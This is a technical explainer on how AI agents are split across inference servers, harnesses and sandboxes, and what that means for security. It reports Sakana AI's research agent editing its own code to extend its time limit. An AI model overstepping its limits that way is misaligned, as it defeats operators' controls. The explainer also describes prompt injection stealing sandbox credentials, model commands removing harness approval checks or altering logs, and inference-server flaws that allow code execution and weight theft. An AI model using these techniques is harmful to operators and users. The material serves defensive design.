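# Separating agent harnesses from model inference servers: architecture and security implications

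## The parts of an AI agent and the machines they run on

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A coding agent, for instance, reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands until it has finished a task. Such a system usually spans several machines. One computes the model's output, another runs the program that turns that output into actions, and a third executes the resulting commands. The way engineers divide these jobs among machines affects how much damage a misbehaving or hijacked agent can do, how much of its activity its operators can see, and how hard the model is to steal.

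### Weights, tokens, harness and tools

A stored model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its owner's involvement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of its model Kimi K3. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token. The chip maker AMD calculates that the weights fill 191 GiB (about 205 gigabytes) of memory on each of eight accelerators, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. The weights alone therefore take up about 1.6 terabytes, and processing users' requests requires additional memory.

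A model reads and writes tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word in a fixed vocabulary. It produces its output one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights. This computation is called inference, and the machine or cluster that holds the weights and performs it is the inference server. Other programs reach the server over a network through an inference API, an interface that usually accepts and returns ordinary text rather than tokens.

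A model alone has no memory between calls and no loop; it answers one input and stops (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). The harness is the program that calls the model repeatedly, assembles each input and interprets each output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, consists of a loop, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps, in roughly 100 lines of code. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, fall in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size, though the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. A harness is tiny compared with 1.6 terabytes of model weights and can run on almost any machine.

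To trigger an action, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names one of the available tools and supplies its inputs. The call has no effect until the harness acts on it. If the action is a command or code, it runs in the execution environment, which may be a whole machine or a container (a walled-off compartment within one). Engineers call an isolated execution environment a sandbox.

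### One turn, machine by machine

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The steps below follow the message format of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this format in detail. In the example, the three jobs run on three machines, although Codex CLI normally runs both the harness and the commands on the developer's own computer.

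1. The harness acts. It holds the developer's request, the conversation so far, its standing instructions and the definitions of its tools. From these it builds a list: the instructions, the tool definitions, a message on what the sandbox permits, a message naming the current directory, and finally the request. It holds no weights.
2. The harness sends the list to the inference API. A credential goes with it, meaning a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service.
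3. The inference server acts. It holds the weights and, while it works, the text it has just received. It arranges the list into a single prompt, adds a system message of its own, converts everything to tokens, runs the model and streams the result back. Here the result is a tool call: the name of the shell tool, a command that runs the project's tests, the directory to run it in, and an identifier. No test has run yet. The server has only produced text.
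4. The harness acts again. It parses the tool call, checks whether its rules allow the command or require the developer's approval, and passes the command on.
5. The execution environment acts. It holds the project's files and the software that runs them, and for this job it needs neither the weights nor the credential. It runs the tests and returns whatever they print, for example that a date function gave the wrong month.
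6. The harness appends the tool call and the printed result to its list, under the same identifier, and sends the whole list to the inference server again.

Later rounds take the same route. One tool call reads the file that contains the date function, another edits it, and another reruns the tests. The turn ends when the model's output contains a message for the developer instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

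The harness holds the agent's working memory. Codex sends the full history with every request, so each request is independent of the last and the provider doesn't need to store the conversation. If every round adds $k$ tokens, $n$ rounds send $kn(n+1)/2$ tokens in total. A conversation that grows by 1,000 tokens per round is 100,000 tokens long after a hundred rounds, but Codex has sent about five million tokens. The server avoids most of the repeated computation with a cache, which works because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. When the history grows too long for the model to process at once, Codex gets a condensed version from the server and continues from that. The harness receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning, and it stores and returns the rest in an encrypted form that only the server can decrypt.

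Step 6 also exposes the agent to outsiders, because test output, web pages and project files all become part of the next input, and some of that text may come from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in such material that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a reported case in the code editor Cursor, where an integration gave the agent access to a database. Text that users had submitted passed through the same workflow as trusted commands, so it could take effect with the agent's own authority without anyone breaking into a machine.

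### Why inference is a shared service

Nothing in the traced turn requires the inference server to be far away or to serve anyone else. Cost does that. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research institute Epoch, gives the relation for the simplest case, a model on a single chip with short inputs. Let the model have $N$ weights of $p$ bytes each. Let the chip read $B$ bytes from memory and perform $C$ arithmetic operations per second, and let it process $b$ requests together, as one batch. The time to produce one token for each request is then

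$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

The term $pN/B$ is the time the chip takes to read all the weights from memory. It is the same for one request or a hundred, because the chip reads the weights once and applies them to the whole batch. The term $2Nb/C$ is the time the arithmetic takes, which grows with each request in the batch. Chip time per token is $t/b$, so as long as memory reading is the bottleneck, doubling the batch halves the chip time per token without slowing any request. The gain stops at $b^* = pC/2B$, where the two times are equal. Beyond that point, a larger batch adds delay without reducing chip time per token.

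In an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip start-up MatX, put the balance point on most current accelerators near 300 requests for a model that uses all its weights for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights per token, and the batch must then grow in proportion, because the chip still has to read all the weights that the batch as a whole needs. Pope puts the factor at eight for a DeepSeek model, which brings the batch to between 2,000 and 3,000 sequences. The same rule gives roughly 8,000 for Kimi K3, which has about 27 times as many weights as it uses per token. Pope estimates that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times more than batching them. Batching adds only a short wait, since a new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, and even a request that just misses a batch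 gets its next token within about 40 milliseconds.

These are rough estimates, and real servers fall short of them. But the gap between one request and two thousand is so wide that the conclusion holds even if the estimates are well off. A single coding agent sends one request at a time, and none while the tests run, so a private copy of a large model would leave nearly all its capacity unused. *Minions* (2025), a paper on splitting work between local and cloud models, similarly observes that a cloud provider can pool many users' requests, whereas a single device cannot count on enough of them to fill a batch.

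Another reason to separate the harness from the inference server is that developers revise harness code far more often than they retrain models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) could therefore compare 35 releases of coding harnesses while holding the model constant. A team that releases a new harness every week is unlikely to want to change the inference cluster each time.

Large models therefore tend to run on a separate machine from the harness, whether or not anyone has thought about security. A model small enough to run on a laptop doesn't need this separation. The split gives defenders a boundary without requiring them to justify its cost, but the presence of two machines is poor evidence that anyone has secured the connection between them.

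### Three computers and one laptop

Buck Shlegeris, who works on the risks of misaligned AI, gave an early, clear description of the whole arrangement in Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* (2024). He was writing about agents that do research inside an AI company's data centre, and he thought that people who worried about such agents were often confused about where things ran. He distinguished an inference server, a "scaffold server" that maintains the agent's loop, and an execution server. He argued that these would almost surely be logically different computers, meaning separate systems that reach each other only through defined connections, even if some share hardware. He thought they would probably be different physical machines too. He recommended this arrangement as a starting point for anyone who wants an agent to be at all secure,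 but he expected even careless companies to use it because it was already common practice. His examples included how the evaluation organisation METR ran its tests of agents.

The phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on" can therefore refer to more than one machine. Shlegeris gives the example of a Claude agent on his own laptop. The agent runs on the laptop in the sense that its harness and commands run there. It can delete the laptop's files, and closing the lid stops the loop. But the model's output comes from a data centre that belongs to Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and the weights never leave that data centre. Shlegeris points out that code on the laptop has no better access to the data centre than any outside hacker's code has. Someone who hears that the agent "runs on the laptop" may wrongly conclude that its weights are there too and that it could copy them.

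The laptop also shows that an agent can have one of two trust boundaries without the other. A trust boundary is a line across which one component does not rely on the other to behave well. The boundary between harness and inference server keeps the weights away from everything the agent does. The boundary between harness and execution environment protects the harness, including its rules, credentials and records, from code that the model has written. On Shlegeris's laptop, a network and a company's defences enforce the first boundary, but the harness and the commands run on the same computer, so only software on the laptop, such as a sandbox, can separate them. Codex CLI has a sandbox, but Bolin specifies that it covers only the built-in shell tool; tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

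The Tokyo company Sakana AI ran a research agent without that inner boundary and reported that the agent had edited its own code to extend its time limit. Shlegeris attributed this to the set-up, in which Sakana ran the agent's code directly on the machine that ran the scaffold, though it advised others to use containers. The agent also once started too many processes, and another time used so much disk space that the computer crashed. Sakana had not restricted what generated code could write to, and hosting the model weights elsewhere would not have added that restriction.

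### Harness or scaffold

Shlegeris wrote "scaffold", but most engineers in 2026 would write "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from armour and horse tack to the test harness of software engineering, then to the evaluation harness that scores AI models, and finally to agents. The evaluation sense is still in use and is easily confused with the agent sense. An evaluation harness runs an agent through a set of tasks, while an agent harness runs a model. For agents, the popular formula is "Agent = Model + Harness", which defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. Barbaste and colleagues trace the formula to a series of engineering articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026.

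Writers disagree on whether a scaffold is different from a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output formats that shape the model's behaviour, and "harness" for the execution loop. Gertler and colleagues report a similar division, in which the scaffold is what developers assemble beforehand and the harness is what runs, but reject it because in practice the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents as it runs. The traced turn supports their view. Its instructions, tool definitions and loop are all in one program on one machine, so the two words can be treated as synonyms when discussing which machine each part runs on.

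Macedo proposes four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop, offer tools, manage what enters and leaves the model's input, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The test is useful, but a strict reading of the third condition would exclude Mini-SWE-Agent, which lets its message history grow. Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of Macedo's definition, still count it as a harness.

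Whether the execution environment belongs to the harness matters more. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes it, along with file systems, sandboxes and browsers. Gertler and colleagues count sandboxing as part of the harness but exclude the weights and the thing the agent works on, such as the codebase. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* puts the harness between the model and a separate execution environment. The broad definition suits people who compare benchmark scores, since a different sandbox changes what the same model can achieve. It works badly for security because, if the sandbox is part of the harness by definition, one cannot ask whether code running in the sandbox can reach the harness, as it did at Sakana. The narrow definition allows that question because it treats the harness as the program that runs the loop and the execution environment as wherever the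 model's commands run, even when both are on the same laptop.

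## Ways of dividing an agent between machines

The two trust boundaries are also the places to divide an agent. The inference cut separates the harness from the inference server, and the execution cut separates the harness from the execution environment. The inference cut protects the model provider's weights, and the execution cut protects the rules, records and credentials of whoever deploys the agent, usually a different party.

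Engineers who wrote about "separating the harness" in 2026 mostly meant the execution cut, though their vocabulary can suggest otherwise. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recommends decoupling the "brain" from the "hands", where the brain is the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends separating the harness from "compute", which here means the sandbox, although in most writing about AI it means the accelerators that run models. Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* and Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* also argue for the execution cut. Luzzardi's company, Mendral, runs a shared agent for engineering teams, and Rivet sells software for hosting agents.

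All four assume that the model is a service reached over a network. Their readers rent models from companies that keep the weights private, so inference already runs on separate machines from the harness. Since the weights were never in the sandbox, moving a harness out of it does not make them any safer.

### How strong a cut is

The weakest separation is between two processes (running programs) on one computer, with the operating system keeping them apart. The sandbox in Codex CLI works this way. Containers isolate programs more strongly, but all the containers on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them.

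Separate machines, physical or virtual, isolate the parts of an agent more strongly. Code on one machine can affect another only through the connection between them, though it can still send anything the connection accepts and use any credential it finds on its own machine. Oxide (2026), which makes cloud hardware, recommends virtual machines for agents because each has its own kernel. Virtual machines take seconds to start, while containers take milliseconds.

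A cut is strongest when the two sides have different owners and permissions, so that nobody on one side can administer the other. The inference cut is usually this strong, because a customer's API key buys output from a commercial model but gives no login on the inference server. The execution cut is this strong less often, mainly when a provider runs the harness and a customer runs the sandbox. For this arrangement, Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting the sandbox's network access, guarding its keys and isolating tools from one another. Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox and cannot know if a key has leaked.

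The permissions a sandbox holds matter more than which machine the harness runs on. If a sandbox holds a key that can start new agent sessions with broad permissions, code in the sandbox can use it to bypass the harness, even when the harness runs on another machine.

### Who runs each part

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs both its harness and its commands on the developer's laptop. The laptop holds the key for the model and usually the developer's own logins, and commands can reach all of these unless a local sandbox stops them.

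Companies that offer agents to their users often start by running this whole bundle in a remote sandbox. In the typical set-up Rivet describes, the company's server creates a sandbox, starts a command-line agent in it with the user's prompt, and collects the answer. Oxide's published examples do this for Claude Code, with a new virtual machine for each session. A long-running virtual machine waits for work, creates the session machines, and deletes them when they finish. This separates users' sessions from each other, but the harness and the model's commands still share a machine within each session, so there is no execution cut.

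A company can separate the harness from the sandbox by running the harness on its own server. Any tool that needs a shell or a file then makes a remote call into the sandbox, and the credentials stay on the server.

The model's provider can also run the harness. According to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic offers both an API for developers who write their own agent loop and a hosted service that supplies one. Customers who use a hosted harness choose whether the sandbox runs on the provider's machines or their own. Either way, the boundary between the harness and the inference server is inside the provider's systems, where customers cannot check how strong it is.

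In November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which customers run Claude Managed Agents in their own cloud or data centre. Customers then hold the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history, according to Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). The model can come from Anthropic or another provider the customer chooses, according to Cornelißen's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has previewed an arrangement in which it runs Anthropic's harness and stores the session history, while tools and generated code stay in the customer's account, according to Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*.

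Finally, someone with a small enough model, or a large enough computer, can run everything on one machine. This leaves no remote model key for an attacker to steal, but the agent runs its commands on the same computer that holds the weights.

| Arrangement | Inference server | Harness | Execution environment | Where credentials are | Strength of the execution cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a laptop | Provider | Developer's laptop | Same laptop | On the laptop | None, or between processes |
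| Harness inside a remote sandbox | Provider | The sandbox | Same sandbox | In the sandbox, or in a proxy outside it | None, or between processes |
| Harness outside the sandbox | Provider | Developer's server | Separate sandbox, owned or rented | On the developer's server | Between machines, sometimes between owners |
| Provider-hosted harness and sandbox | Provider | Provider | Provider | In the provider's vault; the customer's application keeps its own key | Between machines or containers |
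| Provider-hosted harness, customer's sandbox | Provider | Provider | Customer | Split between both; the sandbox holds a limited connection key | Between owners |
| Everything on one machine | Machine's owner | Same machine | Same machine | On the machine | None, or between processes |

The table shows the usual case. Every row except the last has a strong inference cut. The execution cut varies from row to row, which helps explain why engineers argue about it much more than about the inference cut.

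### Managed Agents before and after the cut

Managed Agents, a hosted service that Anthropic launched in April 2026, has the execution cut because an earlier design without it went badly. That design put the harness, the sandbox and the session log (the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions) in a single container. Its advantages were that editing a file was an ordinary operating-system call and that the engineers had no interfaces between services to design.

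But when a container failed, its session was lost. When one stopped responding, the engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, someone had to open a shell inside the container, which often also held user data. Anthropic concluded that it essentially had no way to debug the system.

The design also depended on whatever the agent worked on being in the same container as the harness. A customer who wanted an agent to use resources on a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness itself. The worst security problem was that the container held credentials next to code the model had written. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who got the credentials could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

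The replacement has three parts that can fail separately. The session is a log to which components can add but whose past entries they cannot change, and it sits outside both the harness and the sandbox. A few calls connect the parts:

| Call | Effect |
|---|---|
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input) → string` | Sends an input to a named tool or sandbox and returns text |
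| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves a session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads a chosen stretch of the log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |

In the earlier example of an agent fixing a failing test, the harness reads the developer's request from the log and calls the model, which outputs a tool call to run the tests. No sandbox exists yet, so `provision` creates one and `execute` runs the tests in it. The harness records each step with `emitEvent`. If the container dies, the harness passes the failure to the model as an ordinary tool error. If the model then retries the command, `provision` creates another container. If the harness dies, `wake` starts a replacement, which fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event.

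The log cannot restore everything. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service saves a container's state when a session goes idle, but edits made since the last save would be lost with the container. If a harness crashes after sending a command but before recording the result, its replacement can't tell from the log alone whether the command finished.

During a long task, a harness may condense the history and discard something that a later step needs. The log keeps the original events, so `getEvents` can fetch any stretch of them again.

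Because `execute` takes a name and some text and returns text, the harness can call it the same way whatever handles the call. Anthropic's examples include a container, a phone and a Pokémon emulator. One harness can use several sandboxes and pass a sandbox to another harness. Choosing where to send each task is harder for the model than using a single shell, and Anthropic began with one container partly because its earlier models couldn't handle more than one.

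### Why the new design was faster

Anthropic also reports a shorter time to first token, which is the wait between a session accepting work and the model producing its first token of output. The median wait fell by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile by over 90%.

The speedup came from no longer starting a container before every session. In the old design the harness was inside the container, so it couldn't call the model until the container had started, copied in the project's files, launched its software and fetched any waiting events. Even a session that never ran a command had to wait for all of this. A harness outside the container can call the model as soon as it has read the log. The parts themselves don't run faster on separate machines, and if anything, each tool call now takes slightly longer because it crosses a network. Rivet puts the extra time at about 10 milliseconds within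 one data centre, which would add three seconds to a task with 300 tool calls.

A little arithmetic shows how large the set-up cost must have been. If container set-up takes time $c$ and everything else before the first token takes time $r$, removing the set-up shortens the wait by the fraction

$$\frac{c}{c+r}$$

A 60% fall corresponds to $c = 1.5r$, and a 90% fall to $c = 9r$. These ratios are rough because the median sessions before and after the change are different sessions. But they fit the natural explanation that the slowest sessions were slow because their containers were slow to start.

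A session that needs a sandbox still has to wait for one, but later. In Anthropic's April account, the container starts when the model first calls for it, while in the June account it starts while the model is already working. Neither account gives absolute times, so the percentages could represent seconds or much less. Starting a stock of containers in advance might also have achieved some of the gain without moving the harness, but it would have meant keeping idle containers running.

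### OpenAI's control plane and compute

OpenAI separated execution from the harness in the same month but left developers to run the harness. The 15 April 2026 version of its Agents SDK, a library for building agents, added built-in support for sandboxes. OpenAI's reasons for the separation were security, recovery from failures, and the ability to spread one agent's work over many sandboxes.

OpenAI's guide *Sandbox Agents* calls the harness the "control plane". It runs the loop, calls the model, directs tool calls, handles approvals, and keeps the traces and state of each run. Compute is where the model's commands read and write files, install packages and start services. Billing, audit logs and human review stay with the harness, in infrastructure the developer trusts.

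OpenAI saves three kinds of state, while Anthropic relies on one log. The first is a record of the harness's position, including past model output and approvals. The second lets the harness reconnect to a sandbox that still exists. The third is a snapshot of the workspace files, which a new sandbox can start from. Snapshots reduce the risk of losing edits when a container fails, but they don't protect edits made after the last snapshot.

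The SDK's code separates the harness from the sandbox where the model's commands run, but the developer chooses how strong that separation is. By changing a setting, the developer can put the same agent's sandbox on their own Mac or Linux computer, in a Docker container, or on a machine rented from a company such as Modal or Cloudflare. OpenAI suggests starting on the local computer. A team could therefore fully follow the recommended architecture and still run both the harness and the model's commands on one laptop.

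In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* announced a public beta of a service that resembles Managed Agents. OpenAI runs the harness, the same one that powers Codex, and the customer's application sends tasks and receives events. OpenAI's *Architecture* lists three settings for the execution environment, which can be absent, supplied by OpenAI, or supplied by the customer. Without an environment, the agent has no built-in shell or file editing but can still call tools hosted elsewhere.

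A customer who supplies the sandbox runs a small program in it called an executor. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that the executor opens an outbound connection to OpenAI, receives commands over it and returns the results, so OpenAI never has to connect into the customer's network. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar arrangement in which a worker program on the customer's machine collects jobs from a queue.

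In both cases the customer controls where code runs, but the results still go to the provider because the model needs them as input. The provider's harness also keeps the session history. Under zero data retention, a provider stores none of a customer's data. OpenAI does not offer this for the Agents API and warns that supplying one's own sandbox doesn't change that. Anthropic makes an exception only for customers who run the entire Managed Agents service themselves.

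### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

An agent that can only edit local files needs few credentials, but one that pushes code to GitHub or reads a company's messages has to authenticate to those services. The simplest way is to put the tokens where the agent's commands can use them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that agent-written code can use whatever credentials, files and network access its environment has. Anthropic considered limiting what the tokens could do but didn't want to rely on that alone, since it means guessing what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited token. It chose to keep the tokens out of the sandbox's reach, and its April account describes two ways of doing so.

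One approach attaches the credential to a resource. For Git, the standard tool for sharing code, the service uses each project's access token to copy the project into the sandbox and set up a connection to the original. Commands in the sandbox can then fetch and send code without the agent handling the token. According to *Managed Agents*, a reference file for software that builds on the service, code in the sandbox cannot read the token because a proxy adds it after the request has left the sandbox.

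The other way keeps credentials in a vault, a separate store for secrets, and is used for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. When the model calls such a tool, a proxy receives the call and a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and contacts the outside service, so the harness never receives the credential either. This is stricter than Luzzardi's design, in which the harness holds the model key, user tokens and database access, and a flaw in the harness would expose them all.

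Many programs don't use MCP and instead read secrets from environment variables, which are named settings on the machine where the program runs. Anthropic and OpenAI now give these programs placeholders. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system in which the sandbox holds a meaningless string, and a proxy replaces it with the real secret as the request leaves for an approved destination. OpenAI does the same in the sandboxes it hosts. Customers who supply their own sandbox have to run such a proxy themselves.

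Placeholders fail when a program has to compute something from the secret. Amazon's cloud services, for instance, require a signature computed from the key, and a signature computed from the placeholder is invalid. Substitution also applies only to outgoing requests, so if a program uses the stored secret to request a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

A sandbox run by a customer needs one real key so that its executor or worker can identify itself to the provider. OpenAI assumes that agent-written code can read this key, so the key allows little more than connecting environments. It cannot be used to start sessions or pay for model output, and the application's main key stays outside the sandbox. Anthropic's equivalent lets its holder take jobs from one environment's queue and send results back, so a leaked key exposes every session that shares the queue.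 Anthropic advises using a separate environment for each trust boundary.

All these methods stop code from copying a credential, but not from using it. A hijacked agent that cannot read a GitHub token can still send GitHub any request the token allows, because the proxy adds the token, so the token's permissions still matter. The agent cannot, however, take the token elsewhere and keep using it after the session ends.

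### Should the harness be inside the sandbox?

Luzzardi chose to keep the harness outside but fairly describes the advantages of putting it inside. Everything then shares one container and one file system, and starts and stops together. Existing harnesses such as Claude Code also work unchanged. They store their skills (instructions the agent reads when needed) and memories as local files, and look for those files on the same machine as the project.

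Luzzardi thinks AI companies almost certainly train their models on harnesses that resemble Claude Code, with its particular tools for reading and editing files. If so, a team that invents its own tools to suit a divided system may get worse results from the same model.

He replies first that credentials stay with the harness, outside the sandbox. He also argues that running the loop elsewhere saves money, because the sandbox can sleep while the agent waits for the model or other systems, which is much of the time. Mendral's sandboxes wake in 25 milliseconds. His third argument is that separation improves reliability, since sandboxes are used to install packages and run untested code and therefore often break. Rivet lists runaway scripts, exhausted memory and corrupted files among the causes. When a sandbox fails, a harness inside it fails too, and any record of what went wrong is lost.

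Moving the harness out creates extra work, because a loop that runs for hours on a company's server has to survive every update to that server. Mendral saves a checkpoint at each turn using a workflow engine, software that resumes long jobs after interruptions. Rivet sells an alternative, so it has an interest in criticizing these engines. It argues that they suit agents poorly because they rebuild a job by replaying all its past steps, and an agent's loop may never end.

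Files are the harder problem. Mendral keeps skills and memories in a database so that many engineers can share them, but they look like ordinary files to the agent. When the model calls the file-reading tool, the harness checks the path and fetches the contents from either the sandbox or the database. Shell commands bypass this check, so a command that searches the skills folder runs in the sandbox, where no such folder exists. Mendral instructs the model not to write such commands and scans for them, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is completely reliable.

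The security argument for moving the harness out of the sandbox is now somewhat weaker, because credentials no longer have to be where the harness is. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes running the whole agent inside a sandbox on the user's computer, while a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real key to each request. NVIDIA does something similar with a gateway, a server that forwards the agent's requests to the model. A team can therefore run an off-the-shelf harness in the sandbox without putting its model key there.

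A proxy doesn't protect the harness's rules and records, though. If the harness asks for approval before deleting files, but the model's commands can edit the harness, those commands can remove the check. They can also alter a log stored beside the harness. Sakana's agent extended its own time limit by editing its code, without needing a stolen credential. Rivet makes the same argument about approvals and audit logs. I would discount its commercial interest here, because the argument follows directly from the harness and the commands sharing a machine.

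A harness that runs outside the sandbox still needs rules about which tool calls to allow. It runs some tools itself, with its own credentials and with inputs that the model has written, so text planted in a project file can steer those calls without any code leaving the sandbox. The sandbox also still holds the project's source code and may have an open network connection. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, for example, allow outbound traffic unless the customer restricts it. Advocates of the outside design, too, sometimes overstate its benefits, as when Luzzardi writes that the sandbox then holds nothing for the agent to escape to, so there is no permission model to enforce.

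The choice depends mostly on what the harness has to guard. A single developer who uses a disposable virtual machine, with a proxy holding the keys, loses little by running the harness inside it. An agent that works unattended for many people needs approvals and records that its own commands cannot edit, so its harness has to run outside the machine that executes those commands.

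## The network interface between harness and inference server

Wherever the harness runs, it usually reaches the model through an inference API. For rented models, this is an ordinary web interface like those that serve weather data or process payments. But a harness turns the reply into commands, often before anyone has read them.

### What a request and a reply contain

A request contains an API key, the name of a model, the input and some settings. The key identifies an account, but nothing in the request proves which person or program is using the key. The input is the list that the harness built in the earlier example. For a coding agent, it includes source files and command output, including any passwords the commands printed.

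The settings control how the server generates output. They include a length limit, the temperature (how randomly the server picks each token), how much effort the model puts into reasoning, and whether the model may call tools.

The server usually streams its reply, sending tokens as the model produces them. This helps a person reading a chat window more than it helps a harness, which can't act on a tool call until all its inputs have arrived. The reply also gives the model's name and the number of tokens in the input and output, which determine the bill.

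Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that secure websites use, stops outsiders on the network from reading or changing the exchange. It also lets the harness verify that it has reached the address in its settings. But TLS covers only the connection to that address, even if the model runs elsewhere.

The server checks only the key, so anyone who obtains a copy can use the account. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4. Because the researchers still owned the account, they could read the strangers' traffic from more than seven Codex sessions. A stolen key can cost its owner a lot of money, but it gives the thief only model output.

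### Who keeps the conversation

Codex resends the whole history with every request. OpenAI's Responses API, which Codex uses, also allows the server to store the history, so that the harness sends only what is new and an identifier for the previous response. In the hundred-round conversation described earlier, the harness would send about 100,000 tokens instead of five million. This mainly reduces network traffic, because the model still has to take the whole conversation into account.

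If the harness keeps the history, it has a complete record of the session to protect, often on a laptop. The server can't assume that this record is accurate, because someone who controls the harness can delete a refusal or insert a message the model never wrote, and the server has no copy to check it against. The encrypted reasoning that Codex sends back is harder to forge because the harness doesn't have the key.

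If the server keeps the history, the provider has to store it safely and keep customers' conversations apart. The server also has to check that each conversation identifier belongs to the account making the request. If it checked only that the identifier exists, one customer could continue another's conversation. The harness has less data to protect, but it has no independent record of what happened unless it also keeps a log.

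The choice also affects any machine between the harness and the inference server. When the harness resends the full history with each request, a gateway that handles only the hundredth request still receives the previous ninety-nine rounds.

Even if the server stores no conversations, its cache can reveal them, because a prompt that begins like a recent one gets a faster reply. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which Zheng and colleagues used this timing difference to infer what other customers of the same server had sent. A separate cache for each customer would remove the signal, but the server would have to repeat some computation.

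### Requests that attack the server

Each request to the inference server is untrusted input, and a lot of software handles it before the model does. This software, the inference engine, reads the request, fetches and decodes any images or video, and schedules the work alongside other customers' requests. For a large model, it also passes data between many processes and machines. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, both had serious flaws in 2026.

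The vLLM flaw affected servers for models that accept video. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes an overflow in another project's image decoder and an error message that disclosed a memory address. Together they allowed anyone who could send a request to run commands on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because it can lead to full control of the system. vLLM requires no credential by default, and GitHub's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) reports that the attack was feasible even on servers with an API key set. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw.

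Most of SGLang's flaws come from pickle, a Python data format that can contain instructions as well as data. A program that loads a pickle from an attacker may run the attacker's code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued four about SGLang between March and July 2026. In March, it recommended replacing pickle with a safer format such as JSON. Its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) followed in May. In mid-July, its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described an internal connection that accepted pickles from any machine that could reach it.

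The last warning, from 30 July, covers six flaws. Several let an attacker run code, and one can reveal the server's API keys. Another lets a remote attacker copy all the model's weights from a server without an API key, using functions that normally send weights between machines in a cluster. The inference cut fails on such a server because the weights leave through the interface that should return only model output.

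When CERT/CC published this warning, it knew of no patches and had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers, although the maintainers had started replacing pickle. Its main advice was to keep the service away from untrusted networks. To see what happens to exposed services, Liu and colleagues set up deliberately insecure relays, servers that forward requests to a model, on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, according to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post based on the full paper. Some of this was automated scanning, and a relay isn't an inference server, but anyone who leaves an inference server open should expect similar attempts.

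Large commercial providers put their own authentication and filtering in front of whatever engine they use, so attackers may not be able to reach such flaws there, though outsiders can't check this. An attacker who controls an inference server threatens more than the weights, because they can also change the output it sends to every connected harness. A flaw that lets in one malicious customer could therefore put all the other customers' agents at risk.

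### Replies that attack the harness

The harness in the earlier example could check each command against its rules, but it could not verify that the model had written the command. Anyone who controls the server or a gateway that decrypts the traffic can substitute a different command in the correct format.

The possible harm depends on what the harness can do. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that an agent without write access can't delete protected data, whatever instructions it receives. Coding agents usually have write access. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that the replies they receive can contain file edits, shell commands and changes to a project's dependencies, so an altered reply can change the software itself.

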